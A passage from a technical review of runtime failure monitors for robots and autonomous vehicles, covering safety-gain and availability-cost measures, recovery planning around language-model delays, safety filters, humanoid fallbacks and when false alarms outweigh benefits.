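Availability Cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)

Safety Gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, Residual Hazard is what remains, and Availability Cost is the progress lost to the monitor. When the first two are added, S(with monitor) cancels out:

Safety Gain + Residual Hazard = S(perfect component) − S(without monitor)

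The right-hand side is the hazard of the robot without a monitor. It doesn't depend on the monitor, so every monitor tested on the same component and data must give the same sum.

Nobody can compute these returns exactly for a real robot, because they depend on everything that happens afterwards. The simplest approximation treats each input separately. S is 0 if the monitor accepts a wrong output and 1 otherwise, while M is 0 if the monitor rejects a correct output and 1 otherwise. In this invented example, a component processes 1,000 inputs and makes 100 errors:

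| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output (100) | 60 | 40 |
| Correct output (900) | 90 | 810 |

The Safety Gain is 60/1,000 = 0.06, the Residual Hazard is 40/1,000 = 0.04 and the Availability Cost is 90/1,000 = 0.09. The Safety Gain and the Residual Hazard add up to 0.10, the error rate without a monitor. The miss rate is 0.04/0.10 = 40%, and the false-alarm rate is 0.09/0.90 = 10%.

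A monitor can have a positive Safety Gain without being able to recognise errors. Rejecting 150 of these inputs at random would catch about 15 errors, for a gain of 0.015. In one test by Guerin and colleagues, a monitor that used an image classifier's internal features had a Safety Gain of 0.074, a Residual Hazard of 0.251 and an Availability Cost of 0.154. It therefore rejected 23% of the wrong answers and 23% of the correct ones, which is no better than random rejection.

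The simple version also treats all errors as equally harmful. Guerin and colleagues point out that misreading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30 puts a car in much more danger than misreading a limit of 30 as 20. Suppose that 10 of the 100 errors above are severe, with a harm of 1 each, and the other 90 are minor, with a harm of 0.1 each. The unmonitored hazard is then (10 + 9)/1,000 = 0.019. A monitor that catches 60 minor errors has a gain of 0.006, while one that catches only the 10 severe errors has a gain of 0.010.

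Severe errors can be a small share of all errors. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) applied the three measures to a network that detects objects in images from a car's camera. The network missed at least one object in more than a third of the images, but it missed a car in the path ahead in only about one image in 200. The monitor that removed most of this hazard also rejected 77% of the images. The researchers' own monitor rejected about 3% but removed none of the hazard.

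These figures are only a rough guide. About ten images in the test set were hazardous, and the sum of gain and residual hazard varies from 0.0038 to 0.0057 between monitors, although it should be the same for all.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues used the simple version of the measures to compare three monitors on one task, finding the runway in an image taken during landing. A small object-detection network draws a box around the runway. The researchers counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box that didn't match it closely enough. The monitors check different things:

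- The operating-conditions monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against the limits for a normal approach.
- The OOD monitor measures the image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail (entropy) and number of edges, and rejects the image if any value is extreme compared with the training images.
- The feature monitor checks whether the network's internal features for each detected runway fall within boxes drawn around the features of correct detections.

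The first test used 2,212 ordinary synthetic images of 79 runways, none of them in the training set. The network made an error on about one image in five, so the unmonitored hazard was 0.202. The last two columns can be calculated from the published figures.

| Monitor | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
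| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

The three monitors had similar Safety Gains, but the OOD monitor was barely better than random rejection. It rejected one image in five whether or not the network was right. The feature monitor caught the same share of errors with less than half the Availability Cost, so it was the only one that clearly distinguished wrong outputs from correct ones.

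Together, the three monitors rejected about half of the errors, at an Availability Cost of about 0.3. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement one another, but consider the loss of availability too high for a safety-critical system. Rejecting half of the errors is also less of an improvement than it seems, because the monitors rejected 41% of all images. The network was still wrong on 18% of the images they accepted, compared with 20% of images without any monitor.

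The second test used the same images with brightness, blur, fog or noise added at three strengths. The next table, again calculated from the published figures, gives the shares of wrong and of correct outputs that two of the monitors rejected in four of the 15 settings.

| Corruption | Network's error rate | OOD monitor: wrong / correct rejected | Feature monitor: wrong / correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
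| Brightness, strong | 61% | 100% / 100% | 34% / 25% |
| Noise, strong | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |
| Fog, strong | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Frosted-glass blur, medium | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |

The OOD monitor now had by far the higher Safety Gain in most settings because it rejected almost every image. This is reasonable under strong noise, which causes errors on four images out of five. In strong fog, however, the network was still right on 71% of images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of them. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice. But fog is common at some airports, so whether it is acceptable depends on where the aircraft flies.

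Under strong noise, the feature monitor rejected 46% of correct outputs but only 6% of wrong ones. This may be because it examines the features of detected runways, so it has nothing to check when the network fails to detect a runway. Dario and colleagues conclude that an aircraft should use an OOD monitor to remove clearly corrupted images, then a feature monitor to look for errors among the rest.

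Guérin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" for inputs that produce errors, whatever method detects them. Dario and colleagues also use the term for any monitor that examines a network's features or outputs. By that definition, many of the scores that roboticists call OOD scores, including those based on a policy's own embeddings, count as out-of-model-scope monitoring.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in a third sense, to mean that the network has found too few features relevant to its task, such as runway edges. Its detector reached an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial dataset. That score can't be compared with the AUROC of a detector of wrong outputs, because a network may find enough relevant features and still locate the runway incorrectly.

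### When a rejected input is not safe

In the landing study, every rejected image counts as safe. This assumption holds only if the aircraft can do something safe without the image, such as using another navigation system or abandoning the landing. Under this assumption, a monitor that rejects every image has the highest possible Safety Gain and no Residual Hazard, and only the Availability Cost shows that the system has become useless.

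The effect of dropping the assumption is easy to calculate for the example with 1,000 inputs. Suppose that an accepted error has a harm of 1, and that the action after a rejection has an average harm of h, whether or not the output was wrong. The monitor rejects 150 inputs, so:

Safety Gain = (60 − 150h)/1,000

If h is 0.1, the gain falls from 0.06 to 0.045. At h = 0.4 it is zero, and above that the monitor makes the robot less safe. In general, a monitor improves safety only if h is smaller than the share of its alarms that are correct, which here is 60/150, or 0.4. On ordinary landing images, this share is 0.041/0.191, or 21%, for the OOD monitor and 38% for the feature monitor. If h is between 0.21 and 0.38, therefore, only the feature monitor improves safety.

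Guerin and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in a drone making an emergency landing in a city. A network labels each part of a camera image as a category such as road, building or vegetation, and the drone chooses a landing area without roads or buildings. A monitor re-examines the candidate areas at higher resolution and rejects any that seem unsafe. If none is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is, possibly over a road.

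When the researchers counted each rejected area as safe, the Safety Gain was 0.805 and the Residual Hazard 0.195, so the monitor seemed to remove 80% of the hazard. When they instead scored the place where the drone would come down, with and without the monitor, the gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard 0.212, so the monitor removed only about a third. The scales differ, but the main reason for the drop is that rejecting a good landing area can leave the drone with no better option than the parachute. In some cases the gain was negative.

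Their test of a simulated car shows a similar gap. The car had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out from between parked cars, and the researchers disturbed the camera image in 53 simulations. The monitor removed about three-quarters of the hazard when scored frame by frame, at an Availability Cost of 0.065, but it prevented only half of the accidents. Measured by what happened to the car, the Availability Cost was 0.80, because one alarm stopped the car for the rest of the simulation. Even these results came from a setup that favored the monitor. The car stopped instantly, and the only hazard counted was hitting the pedestrian, so a needless emergency stop could never reduce safety.

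## What must happen after an alarm for the robot to be safer?

An alarm reduces harm only if the robot has a safer action to take and enough time to take it. In Guerin and colleagues' study of emergency drone landings, the monitor could reject a good landing area and leave the drone with no better option than its parachute.

### The time budget

Between the appearance of a hazard and the end of the robot's response there are three delays. Together they must be shorter than the time until harm:

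detection delay + decision delay + manoeuvre time < time to harm

The detection delay starts when the hazard first appears in the sensor data and includes any steps over which the monitor gathers evidence. The decision delay is the time needed to choose a response, and the manoeuvre time is the time needed to carry it out.

Suppose a drone is flying at 2.5 metres per second, about the average speed in one of the simulated AESOP flights by Sinha and colleagues. An obstacle comes into view 12 metres ahead, so the time to harm is 12/2.5 = 4.8 seconds. If detection takes 0.5 seconds and braking takes one second, 3.3 seconds remain for the decision. (The true limit is 3.8 seconds, because a braking drone covers only half the distance it would at full speed.)

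The table gives the distance the drone needs to stop if it keeps flying at full speed until it receives a language model's answer. Sinha and colleagues measured the answer times in 2024 for two OpenAI models, both reasoning step by step.

| Response to the alarm | Time before braking | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at once | 0.5 s | 2.5 m |
| Wait for GPT-3.5, average answer (3.1 s) | 3.6 s | 10.3 m |
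| Wait for GPT-3.5, slow answer (4.3 s) | 4.8 s | 13.3 m |
| Wait for GPT-4, average answer (18.9 s) | 19.4 s | 49.8 m |

The drone stops less than two metres short of the obstacle if GPT-3.5 takes its average time to answer, but it crashes if the answer is slow. About one answer in 20 took longer than 4.3 seconds. If the drone flew more slowly, at the limit of one metre per second used in the team's real flights, it could wait the average time for an answer and still stop within four metres.

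The budget also limits how long a detector can gather evidence. A robot moving at 2.5 metres per second travels another five metres if the detector takes two extra seconds, so a more accurate but slower detector can leave the robot less safe.

Braking at once saves the most time, but some robots can't stop safely, and the best place to go may depend on the anomaly. AESOP's planner instead keeps several safe places within reach while the language model chooses among them.

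### How AESOP keeps its options open

Engineers first define recovery regions, such as a second landing pad or a holding zone. Each region must be control invariant, which means that from any state inside it, some permitted control input keeps the robot inside at the next step. A landing pad meets this condition because a drone that has landed on it can stay there.

The planner uses model predictive control (MPC). At every time step, it computes a plan for the next T steps, carries out only the first action, and then plans again from the new position. Ordinary MPC computes one plan. AESOP computes a nominal plan towards the goal and, at the same time, one recovery plan for each region in a chosen set. Let u⁰ be the actions in the nominal plan, uⁱ the actions in the recovery plan for region i, and xⁱ the states that this recovery plan passes through. Besides obeying the robot's dynamics and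 limits, the plans must satisfy three conditions:

- xⁱ(T + 1) lies in region i, so every recovery plan ends somewhere safe.
- uⁱ(0) = u⁰(0), so the robot's next action suits the nominal plan and all the recovery plans.
- uⁱ(k) = uʲ(k) for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the language model may take. The recovery plans are therefore identical until the answer arrives, and only then branch towards their own regions.

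In operation, the planner works as follows:

1. Before any alarm, it picks a set of regions for which it can find all these plans, and the robot takes the first action of the nominal plan.
2. When the detector raises an alarm, the planner fixes the current set of regions and the software sends a query to the language model.
3. While the robot waits, the planner recomputes the plans at every step, shortening both the shared stretch and the whole plan by one step each time.
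4. If the model names a region, the robot follows the plan for that region. If the model judges the anomaly harmless, the robot returns to its task.

In the simulations, a step lasted 0.1 seconds, T was 40 steps and K was 15. If the answer arrived 12 steps after the alarm, the robot had about 28 steps left to reach the region.

The shared stretch tends to slow the robot down, because a fast drone soon passes the last point from which it can still reach every region. In simulation, the quadrotor descended and slowed while it waited. The real quadrotor first pulled back from the red box, whether one landing box was occupied or both were, because it had not yet determined where it would have to go.

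Sinha and colleagues choose the set of regions by solving the planning problem for several combinations of at least two regions and using the feasible plan with the lowest objective value. This ran about 42 times a second on the Jetson computer, so the planner itself uses almost none of the time budget.

### What the theorem guarantees

Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planner can find a valid set of plans at the start, then:

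- the robot always stays within its state and input limits;
- at least one recovery region is always reachable;
- if the language model chooses a region after an alarm, the robot is inside that region from T + 1 steps after the alarm onwards.

The proof reuses the last plan. If a recovery plan was valid one step ago, the robot can drop the action it has just taken and follow the rest. Because the region is control invariant, the robot can add a final action that keeps it inside. So if there is a valid plan now, there will be one at the next step, and so on for the whole flight. After an alarm, the planner doesn't add the extra action, so the plan gets shorter until the robot reaches the region.

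The state limits and the reachable region hold from the start of the flight, but the drone is protected against the anomaly itself only after the detector fires. The state limits describe hazards that engineers wrote into the planner, such as the edge of the permitted airspace. They don't include a fire on the landing pad, so if the detector misses the fire, the drone can land in it without breaking any of them.

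An alarm can also come too late for the guarantee to help. In the simulations, the robot was certain to be in the region 4.1 seconds after the alarm, but the theorem does not require this delay to be shorter than the time to harm. If the anomaly is an obstacle missing from the planner's map, even the shared stretch could pass through it.

The theorem also assumes that the planner's model of the robot's motion is exact, so the proof doesn't cover errors in that model. In the real flights, the model left out ground effect, the extra lift a drone gets close to a surface. Ground effect pushed the quadrotor upwards as it came down on the blue box, where the motion-tracking system also had a blind spot. The quadrotor made a small jump and then landed, so the error was harmless in this case.

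Finally, the language model must return its answer within K steps. The team timed 500 queries to GPT-3.5 and set K to 4.3 seconds, the 95th percentile, so about one query in 20 would exceed the limit if response times stayed the same. No answer was late during the flights, which needed few queries. Sinha and colleagues leave open what the robot should do if the answer is late. Engineers could choose a default region in advance, but it might be the wrong one for the anomaly.

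### The same monitor with three planners

The team simulated 500 flights to measure what the planner contributes. In each flight, a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment between one and four seconds after the start. The four recovery regions were two grassy fields, a rooftop and a car park. All three planners used the same detector and the same language model, with an assumed delay of up to 1.5 seconds.

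| Planner | Recovery plans before the alarm | Allows for the model's delay | Reached the chosen region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive MPC | No | No | 15% |
| Fallback-safe MPC | Yes | No | 23% |
| AESOP | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The naive planner continued towards the goal until the language model's answer arrived, and only then looked for a route to the chosen region. By then there was often no route left. Fallback-safe MPC, published in 2023 by three of the AESOP researchers, always kept several recovery plans, but it too continued towards the goal while the language model was working. In one example, the drone could reach both grassy fields when the alarm sounded. By the time the model chose one of them, the drone had flown further and its recovery plans led to the rooftop and the car park instead. The drone tried to turn back and crash-landed.

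Most of the improvement therefore came from allowing for the delay. Whether a drone crashes can depend on what the planner does in the second and a half after the alarm, which an offline test of the monitor does not measure.

The theorem guarantees 100% success when its assumptions hold, and the team could make sure that they roughly held in simulation, so the result is less surprising than it looks. The measure also counts only arrival at the region the model chose, even if that choice was poor, so a safe landing in another region would count as a failure.

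The 1.5-second delay was optimistic too. It came from another team's tests of GPT-4 with a conversational prompt. With the step-by-step prompt that Sinha and colleagues used, GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average on their hardware. The plan's length, T, must exceed the delay, K, so a four-second plan would be too short. With a long enough plan, the drone would have to keep every option available for 19 seconds after each alarm, which might mean hovering or barely moving.

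### When the slower model misjudges the anomaly

A planner can take the robot only to the place the language model picks, and only if the model recognises the danger. Sinha and colleagues tested whether models could recognise danger in written air taxi scenarios, each containing an anomaly. Some anomalies were dangerous, such as a fighter jet nearby, and others were harmless, such as a plane on a known flight path. Each model had to choose whether to continue or fall back.

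| Model (2024 results) | Dangerous anomalies: fell back | Harmless anomalies: fell back |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 89% | 10% |

The best of these, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, classified 11% of the dangerous anomalies as harmless and would have interrupted the flight for 10% of the harmless ones. It made no mistakes in simpler warehouse scenarios. All these models are now old.

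The trade-off between speed and judgement may persist even as newer models replace these. Reasoning step by step raised GPT-4's detection of danger from 65% to 89%, but the longer answers take more time to generate. The real quadrotor used GPT-3.5, which answered about six times faster than GPT-4 but made more mistakes on the air taxi scenarios.

Errors at each stage also compound. If a detector catches 95% of dangerous anomalies, the language model recognises 89% of those, and the planner never fails, then the robot escapes about 85% of them (0.95 × 0.89), assuming the errors are independent. The test covered only the language model's decision whether to fall back. Choosing the wrong region would lower the figure further, and Sinha and colleagues say the correctness of these choices needs more analysis.

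### Checking every action before the robot takes it

A robot can check each action before carrying it out, instead of waiting for an alarm and then asking for advice. A safety filter does this by predicting the action's result and replacing the action if the result looks unsafe. The Jenga-playing arm of Seo and colleagues uses UNISafe, a latent safety filter, which means it works on a world model's compressed representation of the camera images.

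Training gives each state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative when the state is a failure. UNISafe counts two things as failures: states that resemble labelled failures in the training data, and predictions so uncertain that they exceed the conformal threshold. From these margins, it learns a value V:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), highest V(z′) over all actions }

Here z′ is the state that follows an action. V is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as it can. Suppose the current margin is 0.5 and the robot can pull a block quickly or slowly. If it pulls quickly, the later margins are 0.3 and −0.2. If it pulls slowly, they are 0.4 and 0.2. The lowest margin is −0.2 for the quick pull and 0.2 for the slow one, so the slow pull is safer and V is 0.2. If V is negative, the world model predicts that no action can prevent failure.

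V therefore takes the manoeuvre time into account. It can fall below zero while the tower is still standing, if every available movement from then on will knock it down. At each step, the filter checks V for the state the proposed action would lead to. If V is below a small limit, the filter replaces the action with one from a fallback policy, which was trained in advance to keep the margin as high as possible. The replacement needs no separate decision, and computing the representation and its uncertainty takes less than 0.1 seconds on a desktop computer.

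Seo and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on a task where an arm must pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. They ran the same policy from 1,000 random starting positions with each filter and without a filter.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Older filter, known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
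| Trained only on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut the failure rate from 41% to 20%. Of the runs it kept from failing, two-thirds succeeded and the rest ran out of time. The older filter was trained on labelled failures but did not account for uncertainty, so it relied on the world model's overly optimistic predictions about unfamiliar movements.

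The filter trained only on successful runs is closest to other nominal-only monitors, since it treats every failure as unfamiliar. It reduced failures to 28% and let almost every run finish. Adding labelled failures to the training data prevented more failures, but the filter then replaced almost three times as many actions.

The "total uncertainty" version differs in how it measures disagreement between the ensemble's predictions. In a task with some randomness, even a well-trained model can't predict exactly what will happen. The main version of UNISafe removes this unavoidable part:

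u = entropy of the combined predictions − average entropy of each member's prediction

If all five members predict the same wide range of outcomes, u is zero, because they agree about how random the result is. Total uncertainty includes both this randomness and a lack of knowledge. When the filter used total uncertainty, it replaced half of all actions, and more than a quarter of runs never finished. Its failure rate of 18% was the lowest in the table. With 1,000 runs each, the difference between 18% and 20% could easily be due to chance, but the difference in unfinished runs is far too large to be.

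On a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had each made a Jenga tower collapse. Fewer replays failed with UNISafe than with the older filter. Because the test used only sequences that had failed, it doesn't measure how often a filter interferes with good actions.

UNISafe's conformal guarantee covers only familiar predictions, not the robot's safety. Seo and colleagues also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it or its view. They recommend a separate monitor to detect when these assumptions fail, so a safety filter still needs an alarm and a response to it.

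### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping is often a reasonable fallback for an arm with a fixed base. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, no response is safe in every situation. An immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with something. The survey recommends a "minimum-risk transition" that depends on the task.

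Under AESOP's definition of a recovery region, stopping is a valid fallback only if the robot can remain stopped. A humanoid standing on two feet usually can, but one that freezes its joints mid-step will fall over. An arm that cuts power while holding a heavy part may drop it, so it should lower the part first. A robot that meets this condition may still be unsafe, because the condition covers only the robot's own motion and not, for example, the traffic behind a stopped car.

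*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a humanoid robot, with three kinds of predefined response: a safe stop, a controlled fall and a recovery movement. A controlled fall is an unusual fallback because it accepts some harm to avoid worse. A humanoid that has lost its balance may hit the floor in only about a second, too soon to consult a language model.

RAPT uses a small recurrent network to check the robot's joint and motion sensors 50 times a second. Each check takes about 1.6 milliseconds. The network learned normal behaviour in simulation, and the team set its thresholds from three one-minute runs on the real robot. RAPT raises an alarm if any single sensor reading is very unlikely, if the readings as a whole are unlikely, or if a reading leaves its normal range.

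On a Unitree G1 humanoid, the monitor detected 56 of 63 anomalous runs, which included pushes, collisions, added weight and motor faults. It raised one false alarm in 15 nominal runs, during a deliberately difficult ten-minute run. With so few nominal runs, the actual false-alarm rate could be from below 1% to about 32%. This uncertainty matters more for a humanoid than for most robots, because a false alarm that triggers a controlled fall could damage a robot that was walking normally.

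Munn and colleagues measured how many anomalies the RAPT monitor detected, but not whether the responses reduced falls or damage. They say RAPT has no formal safety guarantee because it triggers existing responses but doesn't compute safe movements. A safe outcome depends on whether the response suits the robot's posture at that moment, which the 89% detection rate doesn't measure.

### Recovery and the missing control runs

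When a failure does no lasting damage, the robot can try again. Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RoboMonitor* with two robot arms that pack reels. One arm picks up a reel and hands it to the other, which places it in a box. A vision-language model analyzes the camera images and reports the current stage of the task, whether something has failed and whether the task is complete. A separate program uses these reports to start the next step or a predefined recovery. The monitor takes about 0.2 seconds per check.

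| | Reel packing, real robot | Tool sorting, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 40 | 40 |
| Failures detected | 15 of 18 | 11 of 12 |
| Successful recoveries | 13 of 15 | 11 of 11 |
| Trials completed | 35 | 39 |
| False recovery triggers | 0 | 0 |

On the real robot, the system detected 15 of 18 failures and recovered from 13 of those 15, or 72% of all failures. It had no false triggers in 40 trials. These samples are small, so the results are consistent with a true detection rate from 59% to 96% and a false-trigger rate of up to about 7% per trial.

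RoboMonitor's developers trained it on labelled examples that included failures of these same tasks, so it isn't a pure OOD detector. The robot also has plenty of time to respond, because a reel that the gripper failed to pick up will still be there a few seconds later. A robot couldn't try again after dropping a glass or hitting a person, so these results concern productivity more than safety.

Researchers need to run the same robot with and without a monitor to know how much safer the monitor makes it. Guerin and colleagues did this in their drone and car simulations, but most of the later studies did not.

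| Study | Conditions compared | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Three planners, all with the monitor | Arrival at the chosen region |
| Seo and colleagues | Several filters and no filter | Success, failure or unfinished run |
| Munn and colleagues | Several detectors on the same recorded runs | Correct and false alarms |
| Ajith and colleagues | None, monitored system only | Detections, recoveries and completed trials |

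Only Seo and colleagues' test of block pulling included a control without the monitor. In that control, the policy succeeded 58% of the time, so many runs needed no help. The comparison also showed that the most cautious filter prevented failures partly by keeping the robot from finishing.

For reel packing, the published counts limit how much the recoveries could have helped. The 18 failures occurred in at most 18 of the 40 trials, so at least 22 trials had none. If those 22 would have succeeded anyway, the recoveries account for at most 13 of the 35 completed trials. The real number could be lower, because some trials may have had more than one failure and the robot might have corrected some mistakes without help. Switching the monitor off wouldn't isolate the effect of the recoveries, since the system also uses it to detect when each step is complete. A fair control would keep those completion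 reports and disable only the recoveries.

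## When is an alarm worth acting on?

A monitor can detect most failures and still do more harm than good if its false alarms interrupt too many runs that would have succeeded. Whether to act on an alarm depends on the detector, but also on how often the robot fails, how much time it has left and the drawbacks of the response.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a robot fails in 1% of its runs, and its monitor detects 90% of failures and gives false alarms in 5% of successful runs. In 10,000 runs, the monitor detects 90 of the 100 failures and gives false alarms in 495 of the 9,900 successful runs. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real.

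For a failure rate p, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, Bayes' rule gives:

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) turns this into a guarantee. If a monitor has a proven minimum for d and a proven maximum for f, and the team knows a minimum for p, the formula gives a lower bound on the share of alarms that are real. A threshold set from nominal data alone limits only f, so it can't provide this bound.

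Whether an alarm is worth acting on can depend more on how often the robot fails than on the detector. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) reports tests in which the VLA model π0.5 failed in 58 of 1,936 runs on one benchmark, and the detectors flagged about 9.7% of the successful runs. That is about 182 false alarms, so even if a detector caught all 58 failures, only 24% of its alarms would be real. On another benchmark, π0.5 failed in 190 of 836 runs. With the same false-alarm rate, up to 75% of alarms there would be real.

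If an alarm calls a person, a low share of true alarms may also change how that person reacts. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with warning systems that gave more false alarms, and others that found no such difference. In its own experiment, people ignored the warnings whether or not they were reliable.

### Rescued runs and ruined runs

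A response to an alarm can turn a failing run into a success, but it can also ruin a run that was going well. Let r be the share of failing runs that the response rescues, and b the share of successful runs that it ruins. Then:

change in success rate = pr − (1 − p)b

The response helps only if p is greater than b/(r + b). *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) derived this condition for software agents based on large language models. A second model predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.94, and each predicted failure led to a response that either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. These responses cut one agent's success rate on a question-answering benchmark by about 26 percentage points. They helped slightly on simulated household tasks, where the best statistically significant gain in the full test was 2.8 points. An agent had failed about 89% of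 the time on these tasks in a pilot test. With r at 12% and b at 56%, the response could help only if more than 82% of runs failed.

When the response to an alarm is mild, it can be worth acting on less certain alarms. In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated a mobile household robot whose policy plans 50 actions at a time, about five seconds of movement, without using new images in between. Their monitor uses a world model to predict what the cameras should show if the planned actions work. When the images differ too much from the prediction, the policy replans the remaining actions while the robot keeps moving. They set the threshold from successful runs, but also used failures to train the score.

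In runs without deliberate disturbances, CheckVLA rescued 21.6% of the runs that would have failed and ruined 2.7% of those that would have succeeded. At these rates, replanning helps if more than 11% of runs would fail without it. Without the monitor, 38.6% failed, so the expected gain in success rate is 6.7 points. The measured gain was 7.5 points, from 61.4% to 68.9%. If the robot failed in only 1% of runs and both rates stayed the same, the monitor would lower its success rate by about 2.5 points.

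Liu and colleagues also tested a control without alarms, in which the policy replanned at fixed intervals. This raised success to 64.8%, so nearly half of the gain may come from looking at the scene more often. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, similarly recommends comparing responses over the same number of attempts, because an extra attempt can succeed by chance.

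### The last useful moment

A response can prevent a failure only if it starts early enough. Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) measured this deadline in *PREFAIL* for a robot arm carrying an object on a flat tray at the arm's top speed. They replayed each failed run and triggered an emergency stop at different moments to find the latest stop that kept the object on the tray.

The search halves the range each time. If the object falls at step 64, the team first stops the arm at step 32. If the object stays on, they try step 48, and if it falls that time, they try step 40. About six replays are enough to find the deadline. They did this for thousands of simulated runs and on a real arm, where someone had to reset the scene for every replay.

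PREFAIL counts an alarm after the deadline as a false positive, even if the failure is real. It also divides the alarm time by the deadline and treats a ratio of 1 as ideal, whereas Seligmann and colleagues reward the earliest alarm. PREFAIL's ratio makes sense if stopping early wastes work, but an alarm exactly at the deadline leaves no margin for delay.

In CheckVLA, the deadline is the moment after which none of the tested ways of replanning can save the run. An alarm is timely if the new plan is ready before then and the alarm comes no earlier than the start of the visible problem. The second condition excludes lucky alarms in runs that fail later for another reason, but it can also exclude real early warnings. Alarms this early can be common. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), the monitor that raised alarms sooner on two sets of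 tasks raised 29% to 38% of its alarms before the failure began, compared with 7% to 21% for a slower monitor.

When Liu and colleagues pushed objects or the robot during runs, CheckVLA gave timely alarms for 77.9% of failures, typically with 13.2 steps (about 1.3 seconds) to spare. But replanning once saved only 16.9% of failing runs and caused 2.8% of the others to fail. When the robot could replan repeatedly, its overall success rate was 47.6%, compared with 28.6% without monitoring. Of the 140 remaining failures the team examined, about 31% involved a missed or late alarm, and in another 24% recovery had become physically impossible before the new plan was ready. In 14%, the alarm was correct but the policy had no good action available, a problem that a better detector wouldn't fix.

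### Recoverability horizons in RESCUE

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, search for the last useful moment without assuming that a run has a single point of no return. Their method has four steps:

1. A VLA model attempts a task in simulation while the software saves the complete state of the robot, scene and policy every eight or ten steps.
2. The software restores a saved state and tries a response several times, with small random disturbances to the arm's movements.
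3. It estimates the chance that the response leads to success in the time left.
4. The latest saved moment at which some response has at least a 50% chance is the recoverability horizon.

The team tested two responses. The robot could continue with its policy, or it could follow a fixed recovery script in which it freezes, puts down anything it may be holding, pulls back, and lets the policy try again. They tried each response four times per saved state, and 16 times where the result was close. To keep their estimate cautious, they counted a response as having a 50% chance of success only if it succeeded in at least three of four tries, or 10 of 16.

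The full data set has 1,562 runs, 262 of them failures, and 128,340 restarts from saved states. In one of the main tests, the model OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark. Only 14 of those failures had any saved moment from which continuing would probably succeed, with a typical horizon of step 44 of 220. When the robot could also use the recovery script, 34 of the 66 were recoverable, with a typical horizon of step 64. In the other 32, neither response was likely to work from any saved moment, so even a perfectly timed alarm could have helped only if the robot then started the task again.

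The script also made results worse in some conditions. The researchers weakened the policy by adding two levels of noise to its movements. At the lower level, 50 of 51 failures were recoverable by continuing but only 43 by using the script. At the higher level, 51 of 87 were recoverable by continuing and 41 by using the script. The script takes 20 or 30 steps and can make the robot let go of an object it was holding securely, which may explain the worse results.

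A run can also become recoverable again after a period when it wasn't. In eight of 20 failures tested more closely, the script's chance of success both rose and fell over time. A halving search like PREFAIL's could give the wrong answer in such a run, because it assumes that the response works up to some moment and never afterwards. That assumption is reasonable for an object sliding off a tray, but less so for a robot that can drop a block and find it again.

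Horizons depend on the response as well as the situation. A planner that keeps a fallback available, like AESOP's, can move the horizon later without changing the detector.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

When no recovery can save a run, the only option left is to stop, reset the scene and try again. Stopping early saves the time the robot would have spent failing, but a false alarm wastes a good attempt. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate how many false alarms the robot can raise before the losses exceed the savings.

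They measure all costs in resets, so a reset costs 1 and each step of robot time costs c. Suppose successful runs last T_s steps and failed runs last T_f. Without a monitor, the robot has on average p/(1 − p) failed attempts for every success, and each ends in a reset. The average cost of completing a task is therefore:

C = cT_s + p/(1 − p) × (1 + cT_f)

A correct alarm at step t₁ saves c(T_f − t₁), but not the reset, which the robot would have needed anyway. A false alarm at step t₂ adds 1 for a reset and an average of C for a fresh start, but saves the time left in the interrupted run, so the net loss is 1 + C − c(T_s − t₂).

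At the break-even point, the savings equal the losses:

p × d × c(T_f − t₁) = (1 − p) × f × [1 + C − c(T_s − t₂)]

Solving for f gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × c(T_f − t₁) / [1 + C − c(T_s − t₂)]

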